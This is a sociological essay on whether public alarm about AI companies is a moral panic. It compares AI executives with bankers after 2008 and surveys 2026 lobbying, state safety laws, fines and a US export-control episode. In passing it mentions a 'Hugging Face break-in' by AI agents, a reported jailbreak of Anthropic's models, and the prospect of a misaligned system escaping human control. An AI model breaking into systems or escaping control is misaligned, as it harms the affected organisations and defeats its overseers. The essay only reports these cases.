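Critcher also asks who profits from the supposed evil. Alarm about gin in the eighteenth century led Parliament to pass eight acts. The more recent alarm about binge drinking in "Booze Britain" led to no new laws because, Critcher argues, too many powerful people were making money from round-the-clock drinking. Drunk teenagers have little power of their own, but they are protected by the power of the people who sell them drinks. Students who use chatbots may have some of the same protection, since a university that advertises its "AI Fluency"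 programme can't easily campaign against them as a group.

Cohen is more permissive, accepting that campaigns against powerful targets can become moral panics, including ones that threaten the established order. In the decades after his original study, he noticed that feminists, environmentalists, victims' advocates and even sociologists had also become moral entrepreneurs and were campaigning against polluters, companies and governments. *New “Folk Devils,” Denials and Climate Change* (Brisman and South, 2015) applies his ideas to organised climate-change contrarians.

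A powerful target seems to conflict with Cohen's remark that a panic needs a soft target, which he made when explaining why the murder of Stephen Lawrence never produced a full one. But the remark is about what makes a panic succeed. Cohen also calls social workers "middle-class folk devils", so he doesn't reserve the role for the poor. He seems to think a weak target helps a panic take hold and a strong one can usually suppress it.

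Cohen's list also includes a victim with whom most of the public would identify, someone who "one day could be anybody", and agreement that the wrong is part of something wider. The Lawrence case lacked both. By that list, concern about AI lacks only a suitable enemy. A warning about extinction or mass unemployment makes everybody a possible victim, and many people already treat AI as a sign of a wider decline.

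Goode and Ben-Yehuda are more permissive still, because none of their five criteria concerns the target's power. Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, describes the three explanations of panics they compare. A panic may grow from anxieties among ordinary people, an elite may engineer it to distract attention from problems it can't or won't solve, or interest groups in the middle ranks of society may promote it. Goode and Ben-Yehuda give elites a minor role and think the most effective panics combine popular feeling with middle-class agitation.

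However, a panic that starts among ordinary people need not target the powerful. In the summer of 2000, the *News of the World* published the names and photographs of convicted sex offenders. Crowds of up to 300 then marched on the homes of alleged paedophiles on an estate near Portsmouth every night for a week. The marchers were not an elite, and their targets had very few allies.

### Can a moral panic be good?

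Cohen also thought some moral panics were good. In an interview for Vice's *Mods, Rockers, Folk Devils, Deviants*, he mentioned an incest case that people had covered up for two decades, and said that "what we actually needed there was a good moral panic". He thought a theory that looked only at over-reaction would have little significance.

In his 2002 introduction, Cohen says that his own politics involve encouraging "something like moral panics" about massacres and torture, which the public and the media find easy to ignore. He suggests that campaigners might deliberately recreate the conditions that made the Mods and Rockers panic so successful, including exaggeration. In *Whose side were we on?* (2011), he adds that the panics sociologists choose to study are "invariably bad", and that scholars have to take sides. Critcher would consider a good moral panic an oxymoron.

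Ordinary usage supports Critcher. Torture is as bad as its opponents say, so an outcry about it is not an over-reaction, and "panic" seems the wrong word. Exaggeration can also harm a good cause. When Tristan Harris publicised a shaky statistic about AI researchers and extinction, he gave his opponents an easy way to dismiss him, even though the danger may be real.

In Cohen's usage, calling concern about AI a moral panic does not criticize it. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone could agree that the alarm is a good moral panic and hope for a bigger one. Hammer and Andreessen clearly mean the term as a criticism, so they need to show separately that the fear is exaggerated.

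David and colleagues also point out that critics who complain that the media have created a "culture of fear" are inviting everyone else to worry about that culture. Thorne does much the same in warning of "waves of hysteria" over AI.

### Bankers after 2008

Bankers are the best test of whether powerful people can be folk devils. The American market in sub-prime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with poor credit) collapsed in 2007, and by 2008 the losses had set off a wider banking crisis. Millions of people lost their jobs in the recession that followed, and governments spent huge sums rescuing banks. Most people blamed greedy bankers, who had kept the profits from their risks while counting on the state to cover any very large losses.

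Jenks (2011), in *The context of an emergent and enduring concept*, credits Cohen and his colleague Jock Young with turning attention from what a deviant act essentially is to how it appears. According to David and colleagues, Jenks adds bankers, and politicians who fiddled their expenses, to the list of folk devils.

In *Scumbag Millionaires*, Stanley (2012) followed British hostility toward bankers from April 2008 to October 2009. She analysed opinion columns in *The Sun*, a popular tabloid, and the blog of Robert Peston, a BBC correspondent, and interviewed nine investment bankers in three rounds. Early on, the columns and the blog portrayed bankers as fat cats, gamblers and criminals. As the crisis worsened, the images became more physical, showing bankers as pigs, vultures, vermin and handlers of poison.

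*Exploring media construction of investment banking as dirty work* (Stanley, Mackenzie Davey and Symon, 2014), a later analysis of the same coverage, found that it condemned bankers' values and behaviour rather than the tasks their jobs involved. The complaints were that bankers were selfish and that their wealth was excessive and unearned. This blame for their character applied to the whole occupation, including investment bankers who had never dealt in a sub-prime mortgage.

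In this coverage, bankers had every feature of a folk devil except marginality. But the coverage came from one tabloid's columnists and one blogger. It shows that journalists could portray rich men as vermin, but not how many readers agreed. Stanley also suggests that bankers' tainted identity was easier to establish than their blame for the crisis. The bankers she interviewed conceded that some colleagues deserved the criticism over pay, but they blamed the crisis on everyone else involved. A reader could likewise despise bankers and remain unsure who had caused the crash.

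Levi (2009), in *Suite revenge?*, explains why this sort of hostility seldom becomes a panic. He applies Goode and Ben-Yehuda's criteria to white-collar crime and concludes that a panic about it is hard to start and sustain. Frauds take a long time to discover, investigate and bring to court, so there is no single event like the Clacton weekend to outrage the public. Journalists are also far more likely to face a libel suit for accusing a financier than for accusing a young mod. And governments prefer to manage fraud quietly, through regulation, compensation and data sharing. They occasionally disgrace an offender publicly, but they try to calm reactions that might harm the economy.

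Levi thinks that identity fraud and investment fraud are exceptions that could produce a panic, especially where accusers can connect them with a person, ethnic group or criminal network that is already a folk devil. So even when a crime involves accounts and passwords, a panic about it is more likely if there is a familiar villain to blame.

Critcher cites Levi's work to support his claim that white-collar criminals are too powerful for anyone to cast them as villains. Taken literally, this is false, because *The Sun* did so for months. Critcher's argument that nobody can keep it up is more plausible. Levi's *Social Reactions to White-Collar Crimes and their Relationship to Economic Crises* (2011) found that the crisis had changed reactions to some frauds, though perhaps only temporarily. Politicians around the world typically continued to play down fears of elite misconduct, which they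 rarely do with fears of street crime.

The obstacles Levi describes look lower for AI. California sued OpenAI about four months after the Hugging Face break-in, which is fast compared with most fraud cases. The San Francisco nonprofits built much of their case from executives' public statements, and quoting those accurately carries little risk of libel. State attorneys general have preferred press conferences to handling cases quietly, although President Trump has loudly defended the industry.

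The anger at bankers, however, followed a disaster. Most of the harm that people fear from AI has not happened, so the public's present mood is a poor guide to how it would treat AI executives after a catastrophe.

David and colleagues suggest another reason why some sociologists deny that there was a moral panic about bankers. The term implies an irrational over-reaction, but the banking crisis was real, and some people thought the public had reacted too mildly. Critcher excludes bankers because of their power, whereas these sociologists would exclude them because they deserved the anger. The two objections are easy to confuse in arguments about AI as well. A person who denies that there is a panic about OpenAI may be thinking of the company's wealth, or may believe that its critics are right.

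### The scapegoat who can't strike back

Some scholars have tried to explain the anger at bankers using the work of René Girard, a French theorist of religion and violence. In *Mimesis, Scapegoating and Financial Crises*, Reveley and Singleton (2019) set out his theory and criticise this use of it.

Girard thought that people learn what to want by copying each other. Two people who want the same thing become rivals, a rival may turn violent, and each act of violence provokes revenge. In a small ancient society without courts, this cycle could destroy everyone. According to Girard, the cycle stopped when the whole community turned on one person, chosen more or less at random, whose death nobody would avenge. The killing brought peace, and the community then tended to credit the victim with special powers and treat him as sacred. Later rituals repeated the sacrifice to keep the peace. This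 worked only while the participants did not understand it, because they had to believe that the victim was guilty.

In 2014 Henri Guénin-Paracini and two co-authors argued that bankers had played this part after the crash. They thought that by blaming a few immoral individuals, the public had protected the financial system from harder questions. The argument would carry over easily to AI. People who hate Sam Altman might feel that they have found the problem, and so fail to question the competition that would push his successor in the same direction.

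Reveley and Singleton, who write as Marxists, share the worry about blaming individuals but think Girard's mechanism can't explain what happened. One of their objections is that the mechanism has to stay hidden, whereas Guénin-Paracini allows powerful people to set it off on purpose. This objection is fair as a reading of Girard, but a cynical politician can find someone to blame without knowing any theory of sacrifice.

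Reveley and Singleton also accuse Guénin-Paracini of circular reasoning. He holds that neoliberalism, the doctrine that markets should govern as much of life as possible, began when people scapegoated the state and later led them to scapegoat bankers. They say that scapegoating can't be both the cause and the effect of neoliberalism. But the two episodes were decades apart, and blaming the state in the first could have helped create a system that encouraged people to blame bankers in the second.

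Their objection about punishment is much stronger. Girard's victims really suffered, but most of the eleven bankers Guénin-Paracini lists as having lost their jobs had resigned. In February 2009 the US Treasury announced a $500,000 limit on executives' pay. It applied only to companies receiving exceptional government help, which could still pay executives more in shares, and Congress never wrote it into law. Guénin-Paracini calls the punishment "mainly symbolic", which may overstate its severity.

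Girard is therefore closer to Critcher than to Jenks. His scapegoat has to be someone whose friends won't take revenge, so a bank's chief executive, who has lawyers, shareholders and working courts to protect him, fits poorly. In the everyday sense, though, a scapegoat is anyone who takes the blame for wider causes, and that person can be powerful and even partly at fault. A banker who made reckless loans might deserve a tenth of the blame for a recession and receive half of it, and an executive who rushed a safety test could likewise get more blame than he deserves.

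Crises also produce several scapegoats at once. Reveley and Singleton mention that some people scapegoated women workers during the Great Depression, and that American opinion writers routinely blamed working-class members of racial minorities for the sub-prime collapse. Anger at elites did not protect these groups from blame for the same events.

### Actual power and attributed power

Most folk devils would count as powerful if their accusers' beliefs were the test. Most of the people accused in the European witch-hunts of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries were women, and many were poor, yet their neighbours believed they could kill by magic.

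Modern drug scares contain similar beliefs. Goode (2008), in *moral panics and disproportionality*, lists drug stories that American newspapers once printed, including one that cocaine made Black men superhumanly strong and almost bulletproof. The men in these stories had less protection from the police than almost anyone else in the country.

In the 1980s some Americans came to believe that secret cults were abusing children in satanic rituals. Lashmar (2013), in *The Journalist, Folk Devil*, recounts that accusers named hundreds of day-care workers and that the alleged rituals involved cannibalism and human sacrifice. International investigations found nothing to support the stories. Cohen calls this one of the purest moral panics and adds that the cults supposedly included prominent members of the community and kept hundreds of women as "breeders". Cults able to hide all this would have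 been powerful, but the people actually accused were day-care workers.

Antisemitism is the most extreme case of attributing power to a target. Antisemites imagine Jews as "both rootless and all-powerful", in the description that Reveley and Singleton quote. H. M. Hyndman, an early English Marxist, blamed Jewish financiers for the Second Boer War of 1899 to 1902, and the Nazis later blamed Jewish bankers for Germany's depression.

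Wealth alone does not determine how much power someone has, because it protects people only while the courts and police also protect them. Some Jewish bankers in Berlin in 1930 were rich, but they could lose all their property, and then their lives, once the government turned against them. This is one reason to be careful when people angry at an elite start to look for an ethnic group behind it, as people suspicious of Chinese AI firms easily could.

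A critic who says that AI executives control the future has therefore told us very little about whether they are folk devils, since accusers have said similar things about witches. The test is what the executives can do when accused. They can hire excellent lawyers, call a journalist or ask to see the president, and nobody expects a mob or a government to seize their property. The attack on Altman's home shows that they can be in physical danger, but they are far closer to the bankers of 2008 than to the day-care workers.

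AI companies and their leaders have enormous power, but critics can still overestimate it, as with other folk devils. If the argument from competition is right, people who demand that Altman stop the race to build more capable AI assume a power that he does not have. Those who think that the companies are destroying jobs on purpose assume more planning than the evidence supports.

### What each answer implies for AI

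One can treat marginality as part of the definition of a folk devil, as something that makes a panic more likely, or as irrelevant.

Critcher makes the target's weakness part of the definition. Anger at Altman could then never be a moral panic, even if it rested entirely on invented crimes. Anyone claiming an AI panic would have to point to weaker victims, such as wrongly accused students. The campaign against AI's opponents might also qualify. When a president calls people who object to data centres traitors, while defending the companies that build them, he comes close to what Critcher describes, an elite protecting its position by attacking outsiders. Too few Americans share his view for a full panic, but his attack is aimed at people with less power, as Critcher's definition requires.

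Sociologists have found that false alarms tend to hurt weak people, and this answer makes that finding true by definition. If they call only those alarms moral panics, they can no longer ask how often moral panics hurt weak people, or why. They would also need a new term for a wildly exaggerated alarm about somebody rich.

Goode and Ben-Yehuda's criteria imply that marginality is irrelevant. AI executives could then be folk devils like anyone else, and a researcher would need to ask only how hostile people are, how many agree, and how much they exaggerate. This approach is simple and fair, but it doesn't explain why the police survived the Lawrence inquiry so comfortably or why hardly any bankers suffered for the crash.

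The remaining answer is that marginality makes a panic more likely but isn't essential. Garland lists it among the conditions that help a panic develop, and Cohen's remark about soft targets fits this view. This answer also best fits the case of the bankers, because they attracted fierce hostility but little came of it. David and colleagues observe that polluters, bankers and corrupt politicians have reached the media's agenda, but arguably don't stay there as reliably as sex, idleness, crime and outsiders do.

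For AI, this answer implies that a panic about the executives is possible but would be hard to sustain. Critics' anger should tend to fade, turn into lawsuits and regulation, or move to people who are easier to reach. If the public instead stayed furious with AI executives for a decade, and drove several of them out of business on false charges while leaving weaker people alone, marginality would matter less than Cohen and Garland suppose. The answer implies that a powerful target strains the moral panic model without breaking it, but it is the best available rather than settled, because sociologists so far have only a handful of cases to go on, many of them British.

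### What a villain says about the danger

A villain's power is not a reliable guide to whether a fear is sound. Two cases alone might suggest that fears of powerful villains are sound and fears of weak ones are false. The cigarette executives of the 1950s were rich and well connected, and the people who warned against their product were right. The day-care workers accused in the 1980s had little power, and the alleged cults did not exist.

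Other cases don't fit the pattern. AIDS was as deadly as people feared, but many people blamed it on the morals of gay men, who had very little power at the time. The financiers in Hyndman's theory were wealthy, but the theory was still nonsense. Garland points out that people imprisoned because of Britain's satanic abuse panic were still in prison in 2008, though the panic was apparently a complete delusion, so a false fear can also convince a court.

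A target's power may be weakly related to whether an alarm about it is true, but it isn't clear in which direction. Powerful people can suppress warnings about real dangers, as the cigarette companies tried to, so an alarm that gets past them may be more likely to be true. But many people enjoy believing the worst of the rich, so false alarms about them may also spread easily.

The presence of a villain, strong or weak, is not much better as evidence that an alarm is exaggerated. As an invented example, suppose that 100 public alarms are exaggerated and 100 are justified, and that 90 per cent of the exaggerated ones and 70 per cent of the justified ones acquire a villain. Of the 160 alarms with a villain, 90 are exaggerated, which is about 56 per cent, compared with 50 per cent of all the alarms.

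Someone who began with a different opinion would move just as little. A person who thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the alarm about AI was exaggerated would raise that estimate to 12.5 per cent on finding a villain. Finding no villain would be more informative in this example. Only 10 exaggerated alarms and 30 justified ones lack a villain, so the chance of exaggeration would fall from 50 per cent to 25.

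Nobody knows what percentage of exaggerated alarms, or of justified ones, have a villain, and a list of famous moral panics would not provide the figures. Goode finds it "difficult to imagine a moral panic in the absence of the folk devil". A sociologist who agrees will leave exaggerated alarms without a villain off the list, so nearly every case on it will have one. Justified alarms often have villains because somebody did the harm, as tobacco companies did by selling cigarettes.

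Goode suggests better signs of exaggeration, which don't depend on who the villain is. People repeat horror stories that turn out to be false, treat a rare outcome as typical, and don't bother to check. He applies these signs to the alarm over LSD in the 1960s. Newspapers falsely reported that six young men had gone blind after taking it and staring at the sun. The journal *Science* published a poor study claiming that LSD damaged chromosomes, and a careful refutation later got much less attention. The folk devils in that alarm included dealers, hippies and Timothy Leary, who had taught psychology at Harvard, but their social status had no bearing on whether the stories were true.

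The Hugging Face break-in meets these standards well, because OpenAI and METR both investigated it and published their findings. It is less certain whether the break-in is typical of what AI agents will do. The fear of extinction is harder to check because it concerns something that hasn't happened. People can judge it only by examining the arguments and watching how new systems behave. Altman's character may affect how carefully OpenAI tests its models, but it has no bearing on whether a misaligned system could escape human control.

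## How do powerful targets respond, and what happens to them?

The boys at Clacton had almost no way to answer the newspapers that wrote about them. McRobbie and Thornton argued that by 1995 folk devils had become less marginal and were defended in the same media that attacked them, as well as in smaller publications of their own. Garland agrees, and adds that experts now dispute alarming claims and activists defend the accused, so a society rarely condemns anyone unanimously.

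Garland thinks many outcries therefore turn into culture wars. In a moral panic, society as a whole turns on a deviant group, whose members must either change their behaviour or live with the identity others have given them. In a culture war, groups of roughly equal strength compete for status, and the accused reply, just as angrily, that there is nothing wrong with how they live. Disputes over gay marriage and Muslim women wearing the hijab in school sometimes began as panics and ended as culture wars.

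Garland was writing about people rather than companies, but his distinction suggests that weak targets will suffer punishment and lasting stigma, while powerful ones will face rules they can help to shape, bargain with officials, and pay for a public defence. Some evidence already supports the first prediction. Writers suspected of using AI have lost book deals, and police have removed or arrested speakers at data centre hearings. The frontier companies' record in 2025 and 2026 tests the second. Ruinous fines would count against it, and so would officials and investors refusing to deal with the companies at all.

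### Two industry camps in the midterms

Super PACs are American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that put their AI-related spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and is backed by Anthropic, which has given $40 million to Public First Action, according to Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*. However, Sledge (2026), in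 *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic barred the network's nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. Amodei also personally gave the network $1 million.

The industry did pay for a public defence, but much of the money went to groups that favoured more regulation. By late June those groups had spent nearly $28 million and their opponents $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). A frontier company was helping to fund the campaign to regulate frontier companies, and some members of Congress told Earle that they saw this as an attempt to shut out competitors, which is Andreessen's bootlegger argument again.

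The networks' largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. In the Democratic primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

In November, two of Leading the Future's super PACs spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either network lost, though it was evidently a bad year for Republicans and many might have lost anyway. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

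Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Campaign finance observers told him that the industry had noticed how unpopular it was. That is plausible, but safe seats are also attractive because a candidate who is bound to win will be in Congress next year and may remember who helped. Backing winners also improves the networks' record. An article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu reported that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed so far had won their primaries.

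The nickname in South Carolina is a small sign of real stigma, because it insulted a politician over a link with the industry. A rich target can buy television advertisements, but here the money may have made that link more noticeable.

### Lobbyists and officials

Leading AI companies are spending more on lobbying, which attracts less attention than election advertising. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) finds from federal disclosures that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million between July and September 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. Congress had at least 99 AI bills before it at the time. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same three months. Specialist AI developers still spend less than the older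 technology firms, but they are catching up. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* reports that Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million in the first half of the year, while Google spent around $6.5 million, about the same as in earlier years.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit campaigning for AI safety, complained to the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". He overlooks Anthropic's $40 million, but he is right that the industry can afford far more lobbyists than its critics.

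The White House has also helped the companies. Earlier in 2026 it pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Fiefia instead attacked the AI super PACs and "tech oligarch money", and won his race for the state Senate. The industry's supporters and opponents can therefore belong to the same party. The sides are clearer in Garland's examples of culture wars.

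### Fines that a company earns in minutes

Three states have passed laws aimed at frontier companies. The first was California's SB 53, passed in September 2025. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The statute, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. New York followed with the RAISE Act.

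Illinois became the third state with an AI safety law when its governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law is the first of the three to require a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Where the two earlier laws differed, Illinois generally chose the stricter version, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Lawmakers told Dougherty (2026) that the three states make up roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market.

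The fines are very small compared with the companies' revenue. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for that quarter at $17 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The table shows how long it would take to bring in the largest fine under each law at that rate. Some of the dates and deadlines come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

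| Law | In force | Notable duties | Largest fine per violation | Time Anthropic needs to take in that much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | January 2026 | Published framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act, New York | January 2027 | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | 23 minutes |
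| SB 315, Illinois | January 2027 | As in California, plus yearly outside audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | 23 minutes |

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter despite its revenue, but a $3 million fine would still hardly alter its accounts. By contrast, the £75 fine that Margate magistrates imposed in 1964 was a hundred times the fifteen shillings that the average Clacton defendant had brought for the weekend.

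California's penalties also shrank as the legislation developed. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that the bill the governor vetoed in 2024 would have allowed fines of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used for a first violation, and up to 30 per cent after that. If the computing for a model had cost $500 million, for example, the fines could have reached $50 million and $150 million. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators then cut the maximum fine in SB 53, which became law, from $10 million to $1 million. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, and excused false statements made in good faith.

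Legislators are treating the AI industry as a party to bargain with. The law lets a company write the framework it must obey, and failing to follow it is one of the offences (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Only a state's attorney general can seek the fines, and New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their laws, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

Companies could owe much more than these small fines, which penalize failures to publish, report or comply. A company whose model caused a billion-dollar disaster would also face ordinary claims for damages. California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in, which asks OpenAI to give up profits, could cost the company far more than any fine under SB 53.

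Moral panics can produce laws, so a new law is not evidence against one either. Garland cites the historian James Morone, who argues that panics over drink, drugs and prostitution built up much of the American government's power to regulate. How the AI laws passed is more informative. Parliament passed the Malicious Damage Act within months of the fights at Clacton, while California needed two attempts to pass an AI law, and the bill that passed was the milder of the two. Rules have recently been getting stricter, though, and Illinois added its audits after the public mood had soured.

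### The largest flotation on record

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that it offered 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, and that the price rose 17 per cent on the first day. This valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, compared with $965 billion in May. The shares fell below the offer price within a week but, according to Fortune, were about 45 per cent above it by 4 December.

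Anthropic's flotation is poor evidence of what the public thinks of the company, because investors were buying a share of future profits. People have long bought tobacco shares for the same reason without admiring tobacco companies. The flotation does show that Anthropic could still raise money after a year of accusations. It may also give the company more defenders, because anyone whose pension fund buys the shares will have a small interest in its success.

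### Eighteen days in June

The American government dealt with Anthropic far more harshly in the summer. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two models had the same underlying capabilities, but Fable had more safeguards and was for general use, while only selected organisations could use Mythos. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to the models, even one of its own employees. The law firm calls the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented.

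Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that Fable had been available to hundreds of millions of people. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

Several things about the episode do suggest a folk devil. The letter applied to only one company. In February President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", according to LeoDex's *Trump administration freezes Anthropic's frontier AI models over export controls*. The source is weak, but the quote fits the president's usual style. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* found it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted "to crush a company" they disliked.

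But the president's insult was about politics, and people could agree with it without fearing advanced AI. Officials apparently acted on a technical report from Amazon rather than on public anger. They also did not treat Amodei as an outcast. On 17 June, five days after the letter, he attended a working lunch with G7 leaders at Evian in France, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* includes a photograph of him there.

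The security explanation starts with Amazon's report, which apparently described a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that officials feared military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could misuse advanced models. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some software and fix its flaws, that it had exposed only minor, already known flaws, and that rival models could find them without any trick. The company has an obvious interest in saying this, but the government published no evidence to the contrary.

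The government's procedure was also odd for a security measure. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). A Harvard Law Review essay calls export law "a strained fit" and points out that in 2025 Trump's own officials rescinded a rule that would have created a category for models like these.

The best evidence that the administration had a genuine security motive is that OpenAI faced similar pressure. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, at the administration's urging, it would at first release its new GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI's president is a major donor to the network that opposes strict regulation, so dislike of Anthropic cannot explain that request.

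Anthropic and the government had also quarrelled. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and that the Defense Department then labelled it a "supply-chain risk". Bove also cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. This complicates the comparison with OpenAI, which agreed to a request. Anthropic received an order after reportedly refusing one, so the difference in treatment may reflect that refusal more than any hatred of the company. It was also easier for OpenAI to limit an unreleased model than for Anthropic to recall one that people were already using.

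The withdrawal looks like a security measure that a political quarrel made harsher. Officials seem to have had a real worry, but they acted without a published standard and against a company they already distrusted. Documents released from inside the government could still show that the jailbreak was a pretext.

What happened next fits the prediction about powerful targets, since a weak target does not usually get to help write the rules after eighteen days. Before lifting the controls entirely, officials let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos, although according to LeoDex the government had banned federal agencies from using Anthropic's products in February. Anthropic agreed to give the authorities its frontier models for testing before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity.

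The letter still shows how much a company's power depends on the government's. Anthropic was worth nearly a trillion dollars, but the Commerce Department took its best products off the market in an evening. In its statement, Anthropic said it wanted Congress to give the government such a power by law, with a fair and transparent process.

### Mostly regulation, and not everywhere the same

Governments have mostly treated the frontier companies like a regulated industry. Legislators have held hearings, companies have lobbied, the rules have become narrower, and the fines are modest. Even hostile officials have kept negotiating. Federal oversight is less ordinary, because companies normally know which rules they have to follow. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that an executive order of June 2026 expressly ruled out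 mandatory licensing. But *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that companies now need the government's approval in practice, under a framework that officials reportedly finalised in August and declined to publish.

The public has not divided into two camps over AI companies as it has over gay marriage, although some of the language comes from a culture war, including the president's use of "woke" and the White House memo about effective altruists and shrimp. Voters in both parties oppose data centres, and both leading candidates in the Bores primary favoured AI safety. The most expensive fight was between two parts of one industry, over rules rather than whose way of life deserved respect.

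Garland mentions another category that may suit AI better than panic or culture war. The sociologist Sheldon Ungar distinguished moral panics, which usually concern the failings of dispossessed groups, from disputes over large modern risks such as nuclear accidents. In those disputes, as in the one about AI, many interest groups argue over scientific claims that are hard to settle. Garland warns against drawing this line too sharply, because people who begin by discussing a physical danger often end by condemning the way others live.

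The pattern differs outside the United States. Garland thought culture wars were especially American, though Britain was becoming more like the United States, so the quarrel over "woke" AI may spread less easily than the fear of losing control of the technology. Companies also face much larger penalties in Europe. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for companies that make general-purpose models. Three per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue alone would be about $510 million, or 170 times the highest fine in New York or Illinois. The larger fines do not mean that Europeans hate the companies more.

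The June letter was also a different kind of event outside the United States, because it barred access by nationality. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* treats American controls as a sovereignty problem for countries that depend on American models. A customer in Delhi or Berlin who lost Fable that weekend had some reason to be annoyed with Anthropic, but more reason to worry about the US government.
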